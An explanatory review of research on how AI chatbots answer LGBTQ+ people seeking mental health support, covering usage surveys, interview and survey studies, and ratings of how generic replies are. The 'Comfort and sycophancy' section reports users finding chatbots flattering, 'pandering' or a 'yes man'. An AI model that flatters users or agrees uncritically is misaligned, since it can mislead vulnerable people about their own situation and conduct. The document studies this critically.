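# How chatbots respond to LGBTQ+ people seeking mental health support: generic answers and the handling of identity

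## Background: LGBTQ+ mental health and how a chatbot produces a reply

Lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer or questioning people and related groups (LGBTQ+ people) are among those who now take personal worries to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose one of them asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to be bisexual. The chatbot kindly replies that it isn't, that every identity is fine, that everyone moves at their own pace, and that a friend or counsellor may be able to help. Nothing in the reply is false, but it would fit whether the user asked because of a sermon or because a husband had just found some messages.

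LGBTQ+ users often report generic replies of this sort, as did the people interviewed for *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots...* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024). Recent experiments have found the opposite fault. Once a user mentions being gay or trans, the model may attribute a quarrel at work or a month of bad sleep to that identity, even though the user hasn't suggested a connection. Judging either fault takes some knowledge of why LGBTQ+ people have worse mental health on average and how a chatbot produces a reply.

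### Minority stress

Hopelab (2024), a US youth wellbeing organisation, found moderate to severe depressive symptoms in 49% of LGBTQ+ young people in 2023, compared with 24% of their straight and cisgender (not transgender or nonbinary) peers. Both figures had fallen since 2020, from 65% and 31%.

Most researchers explain the gap by minority stress, the added strain that stigma, discrimination and concealment place on members of a stigmatised group. The psychologist Ilan Meyer gave the idea its best-known form in 2003, for lesbian, gay and bisexual people, and others later extended it to transgender people. Stigma leads some people to bully members of the group, refuse them jobs or flats, or throw a son out of the home. Those who have lived through this, or have watched it happen to others, come to expect rejection and stay on guard even in friendly company. Many then hide their identity,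 for example by choosing pronouns carefully and staying vague about their weekends. Hiding protects them from attack, but it takes constant effort and cuts them off from people who might have helped. This strain adds to the ordinary stresses that everyone has, and over time it raises the risk of anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. Not every step has to occur, since a beating does harm whether or not the victim was hiding anything. Meyer also gave weight to internalised stigma, where people turn society's contempt on themselves, and to support from other LGBTQ+ people, which can reduce these effects.

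On this account, other people's conduct causes the distress. The Trevor Project (2026), a US suicide-prevention charity for LGBTQ+ young people, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 13 to 24 for its *2025 U.S. National Survey on the Mental Health of LGBTQ+ Young People*. The charity attributes LGBTQ+ young people's higher suicide risk to mistreatment and stigma rather than to who they are.

Minority stress explains a difference between groups, but it is a poor guide to why a particular person is unhappy. By Hopelab's figures, if LGBTQ+ young people had had the same rate of depressive symptoms as their peers in 2023, about half of those who reported symptoms (24 of every 49) would still have reported them, and we can't tell from the statistics which half. A lesbian student who cannot sleep in May may be affected by a hostile family or by exams, and often the causes mix. We can only tell from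 what she says about her own life.

### Affirming support, emotional support and psychotherapy

Affirming support treats LGBTQ+ identities as normal variations, not disorders to correct. Conversion therapy is the opposite, an attempt to change a person's orientation or gender identity. The Trevor Project's *Project SPARK Interim Report* notes that every major medical and psychological association condemns it. Yet the practice continues. In Project SPARK, a US study that follows up with the same LGBTQ+ young people every six months, 15% had undergone conversion therapy by the third round and 22% had been threatened with it.

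A supporter can affirm a person's identity without agreeing with everything the person believes or plans. For example, a supporter can believe there is nothing wrong with being bisexual and still doubt that someone should come out to a violent father tonight.

Emotional support is also much less structured than psychotherapy. A friend, a helpline volunteer or a chatbot can give it by listening, comforting and helping someone think. Psychotherapy is a treatment in which a trained practitioner assesses the person, follows a plan over a course of sessions, answers to a professional body and has duties when a life is at risk. Chatbots make the distinction somewhat less clear. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) note in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* that chatbots can reproduce therapists' techniques, such as Socratic questioning. But a chatbot that uses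 these techniques has still not assessed the user, and it will not call if the user stops writing.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, picked a keyword out of the user's message and used it in a question. If a user mentioned trouble with their mother, ELIZA asked them to say more about her. Diel and colleagues recount that people found this empathetic, which surprised Weizenbaum. A programmer could point to the rule behind every line ELIZA printed. This isn't possible with current chatbots, because their replies come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

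In the first stage of training, developers gather an enormous amount of writing, from books and news to web forums, and have the model predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including an advice column or a hostile forum thread about gay people, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

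To turn a language model into a chatbot, developers train it further on sample dialogues and then apply preference tuning. Human or automated raters compare several replies to the same message, and the tuning pushes the model towards the replies they prefer. In a common version, developers fit a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model to make replies with high predicted ratings more likely. If raters tend to like warm and cautious answers about sexuality, the model becomes warmer and more cautious on the subject with every user.

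After training, the model's internal numbers usually stay fixed while people use the product. Anything specific to one user therefore has to be in the input, which is mostly text and which the product assembles again for each reply. The input starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the product's developer that may set a tone, forbid some topics or require a helpline number when a user mentions suicide. The conversation so far follows. Many products also have stored memory, which means the software keeps notes from earlier conversations, or searches those conversations, and adds what it finds to the input. The model uses the input to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Many recent models first write out intermediate reasoning, which becomes part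 of the input for the answer. Because tokens are picked partly at random, the same question can get different answers.

So when a user writes "I'm bisexual", those words join the input and can shift the probability of every token that follows. If the product stores them as a memory, they can do the same a month later in a conversation about insomnia. The model can't fit its answer to a user's church, their country or the fact that they still live with their parents unless the user mentions these things or the model asks. Users care about this fit. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) found in seven countries that people who thought a chatbot's replies were more personalised also trusted it more.

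### General assistants, companion apps and mental health chatbots

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on any subject, and emotional support is one of their many uses. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a character, often with a name and a personality, and their makers design them for a continuing relationship. Purpose-built mental health chatbots have a narrower purpose. *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens* (Yesha, Orezzoli and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Wysa, which responds to the emotions in a user's messages with self-help exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. The underlying technology does not always follow these categories. Some mental health apps have relied largely on scripts their staff wrote in advance, while a companion app may run on much the same kind of language model as a general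 assistant, with a different system prompt and more memory.

Most people who seek mental health support from a chatbot use a general-purpose one. In a UK poll, Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 66% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health had used general-purpose ones, and 29% had used specialised ones such as Wysa or Woebot. A safeguard or an affirming style that exists only in specialised apps would not reach most of these users.

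### How many people use chatbots for mental health

About one in five adolescents and young adults in the United States have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, drawn from a nationally representative panel. Of those who had sought such advice, 63.3% had told nobody. Two-thirds called the advice somewhat helpful and a quarter called it very helpful. The team's previous survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), used slightly different wording and found 13.1%. The newer paper dates that survey to 2024, but it ran in February and March 2025, so the rise took about nine months.

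In England the figure is nearly 3%. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of secondary schools and colleges, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. About 56% of the pupils who had used AI for support rated it helpful, and 92% had also received support elsewhere.

Surveys of other groups have mostly found more use than the English one did. They include a poll of US adults by the health research organisation KFF (2026) and a Rutgers survey of young adults, reported by Neuroscience News in *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026). The table's sample details for KFF and Mental Health UK come from *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, a review of such surveys by Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026).

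| Source | Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 pupils in England, mostly 11 to 18 | February to May 2025 | Support from AI in the past year | 2.7% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults | February to March 2026 | Mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people in the US, 12 to 21 | November 2025 | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, ever | 19.2% |
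| Diel and colleagues | 812 psychotherapy outpatients in Germany | October 2025 to March 2026 | Consulting a chatbot about mental health, ever | 30.1% |
| Neuroscience News | 1,500 people in the US, 18 to 24 | Reported November 2026 | Mental health support, ever | 34% |
| Mental Health UK | 2,000 people in the UK, 16 and over | October to November 2025 | Use for mental health | 37% |

The American figure for adolescents is seven times the English one, which probably overstates the difference in teenagers' interest. Timing accounts for some of the gap, but the earlier US survey overlapped with the English one and still found 13.1%. Age accounts for some more. The English pupils were 14 on average, and among the youngest Americans, aged 12 to 14, only 23 of 229 had asked a chatbot for such advice (10%, before weighting). The English survey also counted only use in the past year.

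The remaining difference probably has a lot to do with how the question was worded. In the American study, McBain and colleagues asked people about chatbots, and then whether they had ever turned to one for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In the English study, Okechukwu and colleagues asked pupils about access to mental health support and listed AI among options ranging from information websites to specialist services. A 15-year-old who had once complained to ChatGPT about a friend could truthfully answer yes to the American question without considering it mental health support. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that their framing produced a conservative estimate.

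The choice of definition affects counts of conversations as much as counts of people. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran an automated classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, 23 times as many, contained any mental health content.

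How a survey recruits its respondents also affects the result. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* used a commercial online panel of US adults aged 18 to 49, and about a third of them used AI for mental health concerns more than once a week. KFF, with a sample weighted to represent all US adults, found that half that share had used it at all over a whole year. The panel was younger, but people who join paid online panels are also likely to use online tools more in general. In the review by Bodner and colleagues, surveys that verified who was answering gave an average of 19%, and the rest gave 35.8%. Only five surveys did this verification, and they differed from the rest in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

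The same review estimates that about 27% of AI users use it for mental health, while published estimates range from 3% to 70%. The low end seems to rest on an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which found that 2.9% of conversations were emotional. The share of users who had at least one such conversation could be much larger. The 27% is best read as an average of estimates that measure different things.

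Figures for LGBTQ+ people are scarce. McBain and colleagues broke their results down by sex, age, ethnicity and region, but not by sexual orientation or gender identity. In the English survey, the odds of use among trans and gender-diverse pupils were 2.24 times those of the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 3.09). Because use was rare, this means they were roughly twice as likely to be users. The researchers adjusted for symptoms of depression and anxiety, self-harm, loneliness and bullying, so greater distress, as the survey measured it, does not explain the whole difference. They did not analyse sexual orientation.

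The largest LGBTQ+ figure comes from a brief of November 2026, in which The Trevor Project reported that 40% of the participants in Project SPARK had at some time used a chatbot for mental health support. The figure for all young Americans is 19.2%, but this comparison is weak evidence that LGBTQ+ young people are twice as likely to use chatbots this way. Project SPARK has no straight and cisgender participants, and its age range of 13 to 24 extends higher than the one behind the 19.2% figure. The Trevor Project also recruited the 1,689 participants through paid advertisements on social media, which favours people who spend a lot of time online. The 40% is only 6 percentage points above the Rutgers figure of 34% for ages 18 to 24.

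There are still reasons to expect higher chatbot use among LGBTQ+ people. In the Trevor Project's national survey, 44% of the LGBTQ+ young people who had wanted mental health care in the past year could not get it. KFF found that among adults who use social media for health advice, a third of LGBT users gave cost or the lack of a regular provider as a major reason, compared with 17% of all such users. None of these surveys can show whether the same pressures lead gay and bisexual people to use chatbots more often than their straight peers.

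## What LGBTQ+ users ask for and what they say about the answers

Few researchers have used interviews or open-ended questions, which are needed to learn what LGBTQ+ people ask chatbots about their worries and what they think of the replies. Of the two most detailed studies, one interviewed regular chatbot users in 2023, and the other surveyed a broader group in 2026 that included people who refuse to use them.

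### Interviews with regular users in 2023

In the best-known account of the problem, Ma and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the United States. They recruited participants by advertising a survey on three Reddit forums where people discuss chatbots: r/Snapchat and the forums for two companion apps, Anima and Paradot. They had also wanted to use Replika's forum, but its rules prohibited recruitment posts. Of the 120 people who answered the survey, the researchers invited 49 adults who had lived in the US for the past five years and used a chatbot at least once a week. Thirty-one accepted and the rest never replied.

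Eighteen of the 31 participants were LGBTQ+ and 13 were straight. Of the LGBTQ+ participants, 11 identified as gay, four as lesbian and three as bisexual, and only one was transgender. All 31 were between 22 and 36, and 26 used a chatbot every day. The recruitment survey asked about ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and companion apps including Replika, Character.AI and Chai. The researchers submitted their paper in September 2023, so the replies participants described date from that year or earlier.

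Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two of the researchers separately labelled themes in the same five transcripts, and the team turned these labels into a shared codebook. The two then divided the other 26 transcripts between them, revising the codebook until new transcripts added no more themes. This method is good for identifying the kinds of experience people have but weaker for counting them, because only one researcher coded each of those 26 transcripts and the paper gives no measure of how often the two coders agreed. The quotations come from eight of the 18 LGBTQ+ participants, and mostly from three of them.

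### Affirmation, exploration and rehearsal

Many of the LGBTQ+ participants used a chatbot because they had nobody suitable to talk to. A 24-year-old lesbian had come out to her parents but not to her friends, and she didn't like discussing such things with her parents because they were straight. A gay man had stopped trusting his mother after she went through his belongings, and he thought a conversation on his own phone was safer. The straight participants more often had family and friends to turn to. Another gay man used a chatbot partly for convenience. He had a therapist, but seeing them meant booking a session and catching a bus, and he could open the chatbot at midnight.

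Some people wanted affirmation after others had rejected them. When the transgender participant first came out as gay, friends said that this wasn't normal for a Christian and was a sign of mental problems. The participant's parents were also against it. The participant asked the chatbot whether it was normal to be gay and whether anything was wrong with them. It answered that nothing was wrong with them and that a transgender person can succeed in life. The participant found this a real comfort and said they went back to the chatbot whenever something similar happened.

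Others used chatbots to think about their identity. A 23-year-old bisexual woman asked whether she was still bisexual if she was with a man and attracted to both genders. She found some replies helpful, but said she sometimes only wanted the feeling of telling someone. A generic reply may be enough for that, because the content matters much less.

The third use was rehearsing social situations. Ten of 17 LGBTQ+ participants had done this with a chatbot (the paper doesn't explain why the total is 17 here and not 18), but no straight participants reported it. The lesbian participant practised coming out to her brother by having the chatbot play him. Her brother took the news well, as the chatbot's version of him had, but she thought she had been lucky and that relying on the simulation was risky. Her caution makes sense, since the chatbot could only produce a plausible reaction based on what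 she had typed about him.

The transgender participant also asked for help with dating. They were attracted to a boy, but weren't sure whether he was gay and lacked the confidence to approach him. The chatbot told them to be themselves. The advice was very generic, but it gave the participant enough confidence to go and talk to him.

### What the interviewees complained about

A 23-year-old woman asked a chatbot whether it was wrong to be bisexual and got, in her words, "a whole paragraph" of reassurance. When she asked about discrimination, it told her to accept her identity, surround herself with affirming people and do affirming activities. She appreciated the encouragement but, according to Ma and colleagues, found the suggestions too generic to be very useful.

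Participants also complained that the chatbot offered sympathy but little practical help. The transgender participant couldn't remember it ever giving them a solution. If they were upset about someone's homophobia, it might suggest talking to that person, but mostly it said it was sorry this had happened. A gay man said the chatbot would always tell him he was a great person and should focus on his goals, whereas people on Reddit might tell him to sue his manager. A lesbian participant also preferred online forums, because the opinions there came from different people who had lived through something similar.

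These participants asked for more specific help, but specific advice can be worse than generic advice if it ignores the person's circumstances. One chatbot told a gay man whose colleagues had stopped inviting him to lunch that he should quit his job and try to improve himself.

Ma and colleagues also conclude that chatbots often treated LGBTQ+ people as a uniform group, but their evidence for this is thin. The quotation that follows the claim is from a straight woman, who said that her chatbot was "very general" and might forget by tomorrow whatever she told it about herself. Her complaint is about memory, and other users made it too. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Most were positive about the experience, but they also wanted the chatbots to have a more human-like memory. At least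 part of what people called impersonal in 2023 and 2024 was therefore a product limitation that affected all users.

### 15 of 18 against 5 of 13

In the study, 15 of the 18 LGBTQ+ participants (83%) were dissatisfied with the lack of personalisation, compared with 5 of the 13 straight participants (38%). Some straight participants liked generic suggestions. One was pleased that a chatbot would offer 10 or 15 options, such as lifestyle changes, mindfulness activities and links to mental health websites, and leave the choice to the user.

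The main problem with this comparison is that the researchers asked the two groups different questions. They asked LGBTQ+ participants about using chatbots for support related to their identity, whether the chatbot had adequately understood their experiences, and whether they could recall a time when it fell short. They asked straight participants only about mental wellness and social support in general. Both groups could talk about unhelpful replies and suggest improvements, but LGBTQ+ participants had several more opportunities to say that the chatbot had failed to understand them. Chance is a smaller concern, even though the samples are small. If the two groups were equally likely to be dissatisfied, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in 50 (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts).

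The two groups were also talking about different problems. A list of 15 options is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to feel less stressed, but it is much less useful to someone whose parents object to them being gay, because the right advice depends on the parents and on whether the person still lives with them. Straight people have problems of this kind too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look into whether their straight participants had asked chatbots about immigration, race or money. If they had, the two groups might have looked more alike. So we can't tell from the count whether LGBTQ+ users get less personal replies than other people, or whether anyone with a complicated personal problem finds these replies too general.

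The study included only people who used a chatbot at least weekly, which excluded anyone who had tried one and given up. This probably made the sample more favourable to chatbots than LGBTQ+ people in general, which makes it more striking that 15 of the 18 were dissatisfied. But frequent users had also received more replies they could complain about. Fifteen of the 18 used a chatbot daily, so at least 12 were dissatisfied and still used one every day.

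The study had one transgender participant and nobody over 36, so it provides very little evidence about transgender people or older LGBTQ+ people. I trust it as evidence that the complaint exists and of the form it took among young, mostly gay and lesbian users in 2023. I trust it much less on the size of the difference from straight users.

### A broader survey in 2026

Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, reached people whom the 2023 study had screened out. In August and September 2026 they surveyed adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and did not require them to use chatbots. Of the 100 completed surveys, they discarded 21 for signs of bot activity or poor quality and six because the answers were not mainly in English. That left 73 respondents in 17 countries, of whom 60 were LGBTQ+ and 13 were not.

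The study recruited respondents in two rounds. The first was open to English speakers anywhere and drew 53 people, but too few of them were transgender. The second was open only to transgender people living in the United States and drew the other 20. At least 20 of the study's 21 transgender respondents therefore lived in the United States, so comparing them with everyone else also largely means comparing Americans with people in other countries.

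The survey described 15 situations, five in each of three areas. The mental health situations included anxiety or isolation at work and a conflict between one's own values and one's family's values. Those on gender and sexual health ranged from understanding one's orientation to the side effects of oestrogen. The relationship situations included setting boundaries with a new partner and finding films about relationships like one's own. For each of the 15, respondents said whether they had ever asked a chatbot for such advice. Those who had could explain why and rate the reply, while the rest said whether they would consider it and why.

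### How much LGBTQ+ respondents used chatbots

According to the paper's text, 19.8% of LGBTQ+ respondents had used a chatbot in at least one of the 15 situations, compared with 29.4% of respondents who were neither LGBTQ+ nor transgender. These figures fit shares of answers, but they can't be shares of people. The second group had 12 members (one of the 13 non-LGBTQ+ respondents was transgender), and 29.4% of 12 is about three and a half people. Twelve people answering 15 questions would give 180 answers, and 53 of those is 29.4%. The 60 LGBTQ+ respondents would give 900 answers, and 178 of those is 19.8%.

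On this reading, the average LGBTQ+ respondent had used a chatbot in about three of the 15 situations, and the average respondent in the other group in more than four. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites earlier surveys in which 24% to 47% of adults had used chatbots for mental health support. The 19.8% figure is not comparable with that range, because the share of people who had used a chatbot at least once could be far higher.

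Hobbs and colleagues estimated the difference between the groups with a Bayesian hierarchical model. It treats each answer as a yes or a no, and the probability of a yes depends on the situation, on whether the respondent is LGBTQ+ and on how readily that person uses chatbots. The model includes this individual tendency because 15 answers from one enthusiast are much weaker evidence than one answer each from 15 people. It starts from mild assumptions about how large the differences are likely to be and updates them with the data. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies within the resulting 95% credible interval.

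| Comparison | Difference in use (percentage points) | 95% credible interval | Probability that use is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ and other respondents, all 15 situations | −8.5 | −18.6 to 0.5 | 96.7% |
| The same, relationships | −10.0 | −21.7 to −0.4 | 98.0% |
| The same, mental health | −10.0 | −22.8 to 2.1 | 94.5% |
| The same, gender and sexual health | −5.4 | −14.3 to 2.0 | 90.8% |
| Transgender and other respondents, all 15 situations | −5.0 | −12.4 to 2.5 | 90.5% |

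All the estimates point to lower use among LGBTQ+ respondents, but only the interval for relationships excludes zero. After adjusting for whether respondents live in the US, that interval includes zero too. The difference for relationships shrinks to 8.5 points, with an interval from 20.4 points lower to 1.5 points higher, and the overall difference shrinks to 6.9 points. The comparison group also has only 13 people, so a few unusually keen users could change the result.

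Lower overall chatbot use doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers compared people who used chatbots about equally often, LGBTQ+ and other respondents still differed by 8.0 points, but the difference for transgender respondents roughly halved, to 2.6 points.

Hobbs and colleagues found lower use, whereas Okechukwu and colleagues found higher use among trans and gender-diverse pupils in England. The English survey was far larger, so it is much better evidence of how common such use is, at least among English teenagers. The Prolific sample used by Hobbs and colleagues was also unusually accustomed to chatbots, with 10 of the 12 people in the comparison group using one at least daily. Their result may hold for adults like those in the sample, but it is weak evidence about LGBTQ+ people in general.

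### Transgender respondents were much less positive

The groups differed more in attitude than in use. Seven of the 21 transgender respondents (33.3%) felt positive about using chatbots, compared with 29 of the 40 other LGBTQ+ respondents (72.5%) and 10 of the remaining 12 respondents (83.3%). Five of the transgender respondents (23.8%) had very negative views.

Sixty per cent of the LGBTQ+ respondents felt positive and 20% felt negative, but most of those who felt positive weren't transgender, so the overall figures don't show how transgender respondents felt.

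Almost all the transgender respondents seem to have come from the American round, so some of this gap may reflect American attitudes to AI. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because a 2025 study by Haimson and colleagues, conducted entirely in the US, found that transgender and nonbinary people viewed AI more negatively than cisgender people did. The free-text answers to the 2026 survey suggest that one reason is fear of what might happen to a record of their identity.

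### Why people turn to chatbots or refuse them

Nine of the researchers labelled the free-text answers and grouped the labels into broader reasons for using or avoiding chatbots. One of the clearest was whether the respondent had anybody else to ask. A bisexual respondent wouldn't use a chatbot for mental health because friends and family could help better. Others had nobody like that, or lived in communities that stigmatised mental illness. One respondent had been suicidal, and said the chatbot had given them many ways to seek help. Money also came up often. One respondent used chatbots because they were free, but would always have preferred a therapist.

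Some respondents thought chatbots were less biased than the people around them. A lesbian in a rural, religious area who was considering whether she was non-binary said she would be much more comfortable asking "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than a person there. The review *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* reports that 20 rural LGBTQ+ young people in the US liked the idea of a chatbot, partly because they would feel less anxious talking to something that wasn't a real person.

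Only two respondents to the 2026 survey gave the chatbot's own social biases as a reason to avoid it, but this doesn't show that the replies were unbiased. A chatbot's bias is harder to notice than a neighbour's disapproval, because users can't see how the same chatbot would have answered a straight person. These respondents were also comparing the chatbot with their surroundings, so it only had to be less hostile than those to seem better.

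Respondents disagreed sharply about how personal the replies were. Several called chatbots' advice generic, superficial or standard, and others doubted that a chatbot would understand their context well enough to answer. But several valued getting specific answers to complicated questions. One genderqueer respondent said that her assistant knew her history and gave replies that were "nuanced, well-structured, and generally unbiased". The straight woman in the 2023 interviews had felt the lack of this kind of stored memory.

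The lesbian who trusted a chatbot over her neighbours was also one of the users who called its advice generic. These views are compatible, since a generic reply is unlikely to condemn anyone, and that may be enough for a person who expects condemnation.

Opinion also depended on the kind of question. Respondents broadly agreed that chatbots were good at gathering and summarising information, though some worried about invented facts. The summaries helped transgender respondents in particular, because information on gender-affirming care is scattered. One transgender man found that online sources disagreed about the physical changes testosterone causes, and wanted an easy overview. Respondents disagreed much more about using chatbots for questions about feelings and relationships. Some thought a chatbot had no basis for an opinion on these because it has no body, gender or experience of life.

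### Comfort and sycophancy

Several respondents complained of sycophancy, meaning that chatbots tend to agree with or flatter the user. They called chatbots "pandering" or "too pro-me", and one said this could lead to dangerous situations or to people never questioning their own behaviour. Others liked that a chatbot validated their emotions and let them vent. The respondent who complained of pandering and another who called chatbots a "yes man" also valued them as an outlet for frustration.

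Hobbs and colleagues treat much of this appreciation as a liking for sycophancy, which seems too broad. One respondent they cite wanted affirmation about identifying as a trans man, and had found other sources slow, disheartening and sometimes transphobic, even within the LGBTQ+ community. Telling this person that nothing is wrong with being a trans man is affirming support, and it would be just as accurate if the user had not wanted to hear it. The reply would become sycophantic if the chatbot also agreed, for instance, that every friend who had asked a clumsy question was hostile.

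### Private from whom?

Respondents disagreed about whether chatbots were private, largely because they were worried about different people. Some feared friends and relatives, so they considered a conversation private if nobody they knew would hear about it. One asked a chatbot instead of a friend how their sexual orientation might change after transitioning, because they were in the closet at the time. A gay man asked Gemini whether he could be happy with a family.

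Others feared the company that ran the chatbot, or anyone who might get its data. Some didn't want to mention being LGBTQ+ at all. One transgender man, who otherwise felt positive about chatbots, worried that they might be connected to a government effort to track transgender people. He called this "conspiracy stuff" himself, but given recent attitudes he tried not to leave a record. The researchers point out that people who aren't out benefit most from a confidant outside their social circle, but would also be hurt most if the conversation leaked. Some of the 2023 interviewees knowingly accepted that a stranger at the company might read their messages, because a stranger would not tell their friends.

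Some generic replies may result from this sensible caution, when users leave out their identity, family or country for safety.

Some respondents had concerns about other people's privacy when using chatbots for relationship advice. One thought that asking a chatbot about intimacy with a partner would violate the partner's consent, and another would end a relationship if they found out their partner had used AI for help with it. Only 12% of LGBTQ+ respondents had used or would use a chatbot to prepare for a new sexual experience, compared with an average of 39% for the other relationship situations.

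Of the 13 respondents with negative views of AI, six rejected it altogether rather than for any particular fault, so better replies would make no difference to them. One transgender lesbian who had never used a chatbot said she would "be better off talking to a wall".

### How both studies can be right

In the 2023 interviews, LGBTQ+ people relied heavily on chatbots, while in the 2026 survey they used them somewhat less than others did. Both can be true because Ma and colleagues interviewed only people who used chatbots at least weekly. We can learn from their study why such people keep coming back, but not how common they are. The transgender lesbian who would rather talk to a wall would not have qualified. A group can include both more people who refuse chatbots and more who depend on them than other groups do, especially if its members differ a lot in how much support they have from family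 and friends.

The disagreement over generic replies also has a good deal to do with who was speaking. In 2023, regular users described replies they had received to problems at home or at work. In 2026, much of the criticism came from respondents explaining why they would not ask a chatbot. Their criticism reflects chatbots' reputation, which may not match the replies they would have received. The praise often came from people who had little else to compare the chatbot with. The 2023 interviewees who were hardest on chatbots had found better support from strangers on Reddit who had been through the same thing.

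The products had also changed in the three years between the two sets of answers, and a chatbot that remembers a user's situation can give more personal replies than one that starts afresh each day. But Hobbs and colleagues did not repeat the 2023 interview questions or count how many respondents found the replies generic, so we can't tell from their survey whether the complaint has become rarer. They also studied only what people said about chatbots, and finding out whether a reply is generic requires looking at the reply itself.

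## Measuring how generic a reply is

Researchers can measure how generic a reply is by asking people to judge it against the message it answers, or by comparing it with the same chatbot's replies to other users. *The Colorful Future of LLMs* (Lissak, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used both methods on advice for LGBTQ+ teenagers. It tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) no later than early 2024, so its scores don't describe current chatbots. Nobody seems to have published either measurement for a model from 2025 or 2026. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT more recently, but used yes-or-no coding instead of the 2024 paper's scale.

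### Ten questions about each reply

Lissak and colleagues wrote their scale with psychologists and psychiatrists who specialise in LGBTQ+ people, drawing on professional and government guidelines. They collected 1,000 posts from r/LGBTeens, a Reddit forum for LGBTQ+ teenagers, by searching for words such as homophobia, depression, suicide and religion, then sampled 80. For each post they took the most upvoted comment and generated replies from Bard, from ChatGPT, and from ChatGPT with a longer set of instructions called "Guided Supporter".

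Three queer evaluators with academic degrees scored the replies after an hour of training. For each of the ten traits, they answered yes (1), partially (0.5), no (0) or irrelevant (0). The score is the average over all replies.

| Trait | What the evaluators judged | ChatGPT | Bard | Top Reddit comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness | Acceptance of LGBTQ+ people, including care with pronouns | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
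| Sensitivity and openness | Tact, and openness to further dialogue | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Emotional validation | Treating the writer's feelings as valid | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Mental status | Fit with states such as depression or minority stress | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Personal and sociocultural circumstances | Use of the writer's family, relationships, culture and religion | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
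| Support networks | Pointing to allies in the writer's own circle | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy and resources | Correct information and relevant resources | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Safety | Safe advice that respects the writer's pace | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Authenticity | Seeming genuine | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Completeness | Covering the whole situation | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Both chatbots scored higher than the Reddit comments on every trait except inclusiveness and authenticity. Both scored lowest on personal circumstances, the trait closest to what the interviewees in 2023 complained about. The evaluators gave a full "yes" on this trait to only 7% of ChatGPT's replies and 6% of Bard's. They rated about half the replies "partially", which under the guidelines means the reply dealt with the writer's circumstances incompletely or superficially.

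### Counting "irrelevant" as zero

The scoring rule makes some replies look worse than they were, because it gives a reply zero points when the question doesn't apply to it. Suppose the evaluators rate 80 replies on one trait and answer yes for 20, partially for 10, no for 30 and irrelevant for 20. A yes earns one point and a partially earns half a point, so the total is 25. Dividing by all 80 replies gives a score of 0.31. Leaving out the 20 replies to which the question didn't apply raises the score to 0.42.

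In the real data, evaluators also chose "irrelevant" when a chatbot had failed to produce a reply. They chose it for 15% or 16% of Bard's replies on each of the ten traits, as we would expect if most of these were failed replies. This explains why Bard seems less inclusive than the Reddit comments. When asked whether its replies were inclusive, evaluators answered "yes" for 85% and "irrelevant" for the other 15%, so they rated every reply they could judge as inclusive. The same was true of ChatGPT, with 93% "yes" and 7% "irrelevant".

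Scoring a failed reply as zero is reasonable for measuring how much a chatbot helps, since a teenager who gets no answer hasn't received any support. It is misleading for measuring how generic the replies are, because a missing reply isn't a generic one. Without the irrelevant answers, the score for personal circumstances rises to 0.34 for ChatGPT and 0.39 for Bard, while the Reddit comments stay at 0.11. The authenticity score rises to 0.66 for ChatGPT and about 0.81 for Bard. The chatbots' weak points remain, but Bard looks clearly better than ChatGPT on both measures.

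### Higher scores and worse impressions

The evaluators were much less favourable to the chatbots in their written comments than in their scores. They called the replies lengthy, repetitive, monotonous and synthetic. One compared them to "extremely patient customer service" and found them hard to take seriously. Another found the same replies repetitive but more sensitive and inclusive than the human ones.

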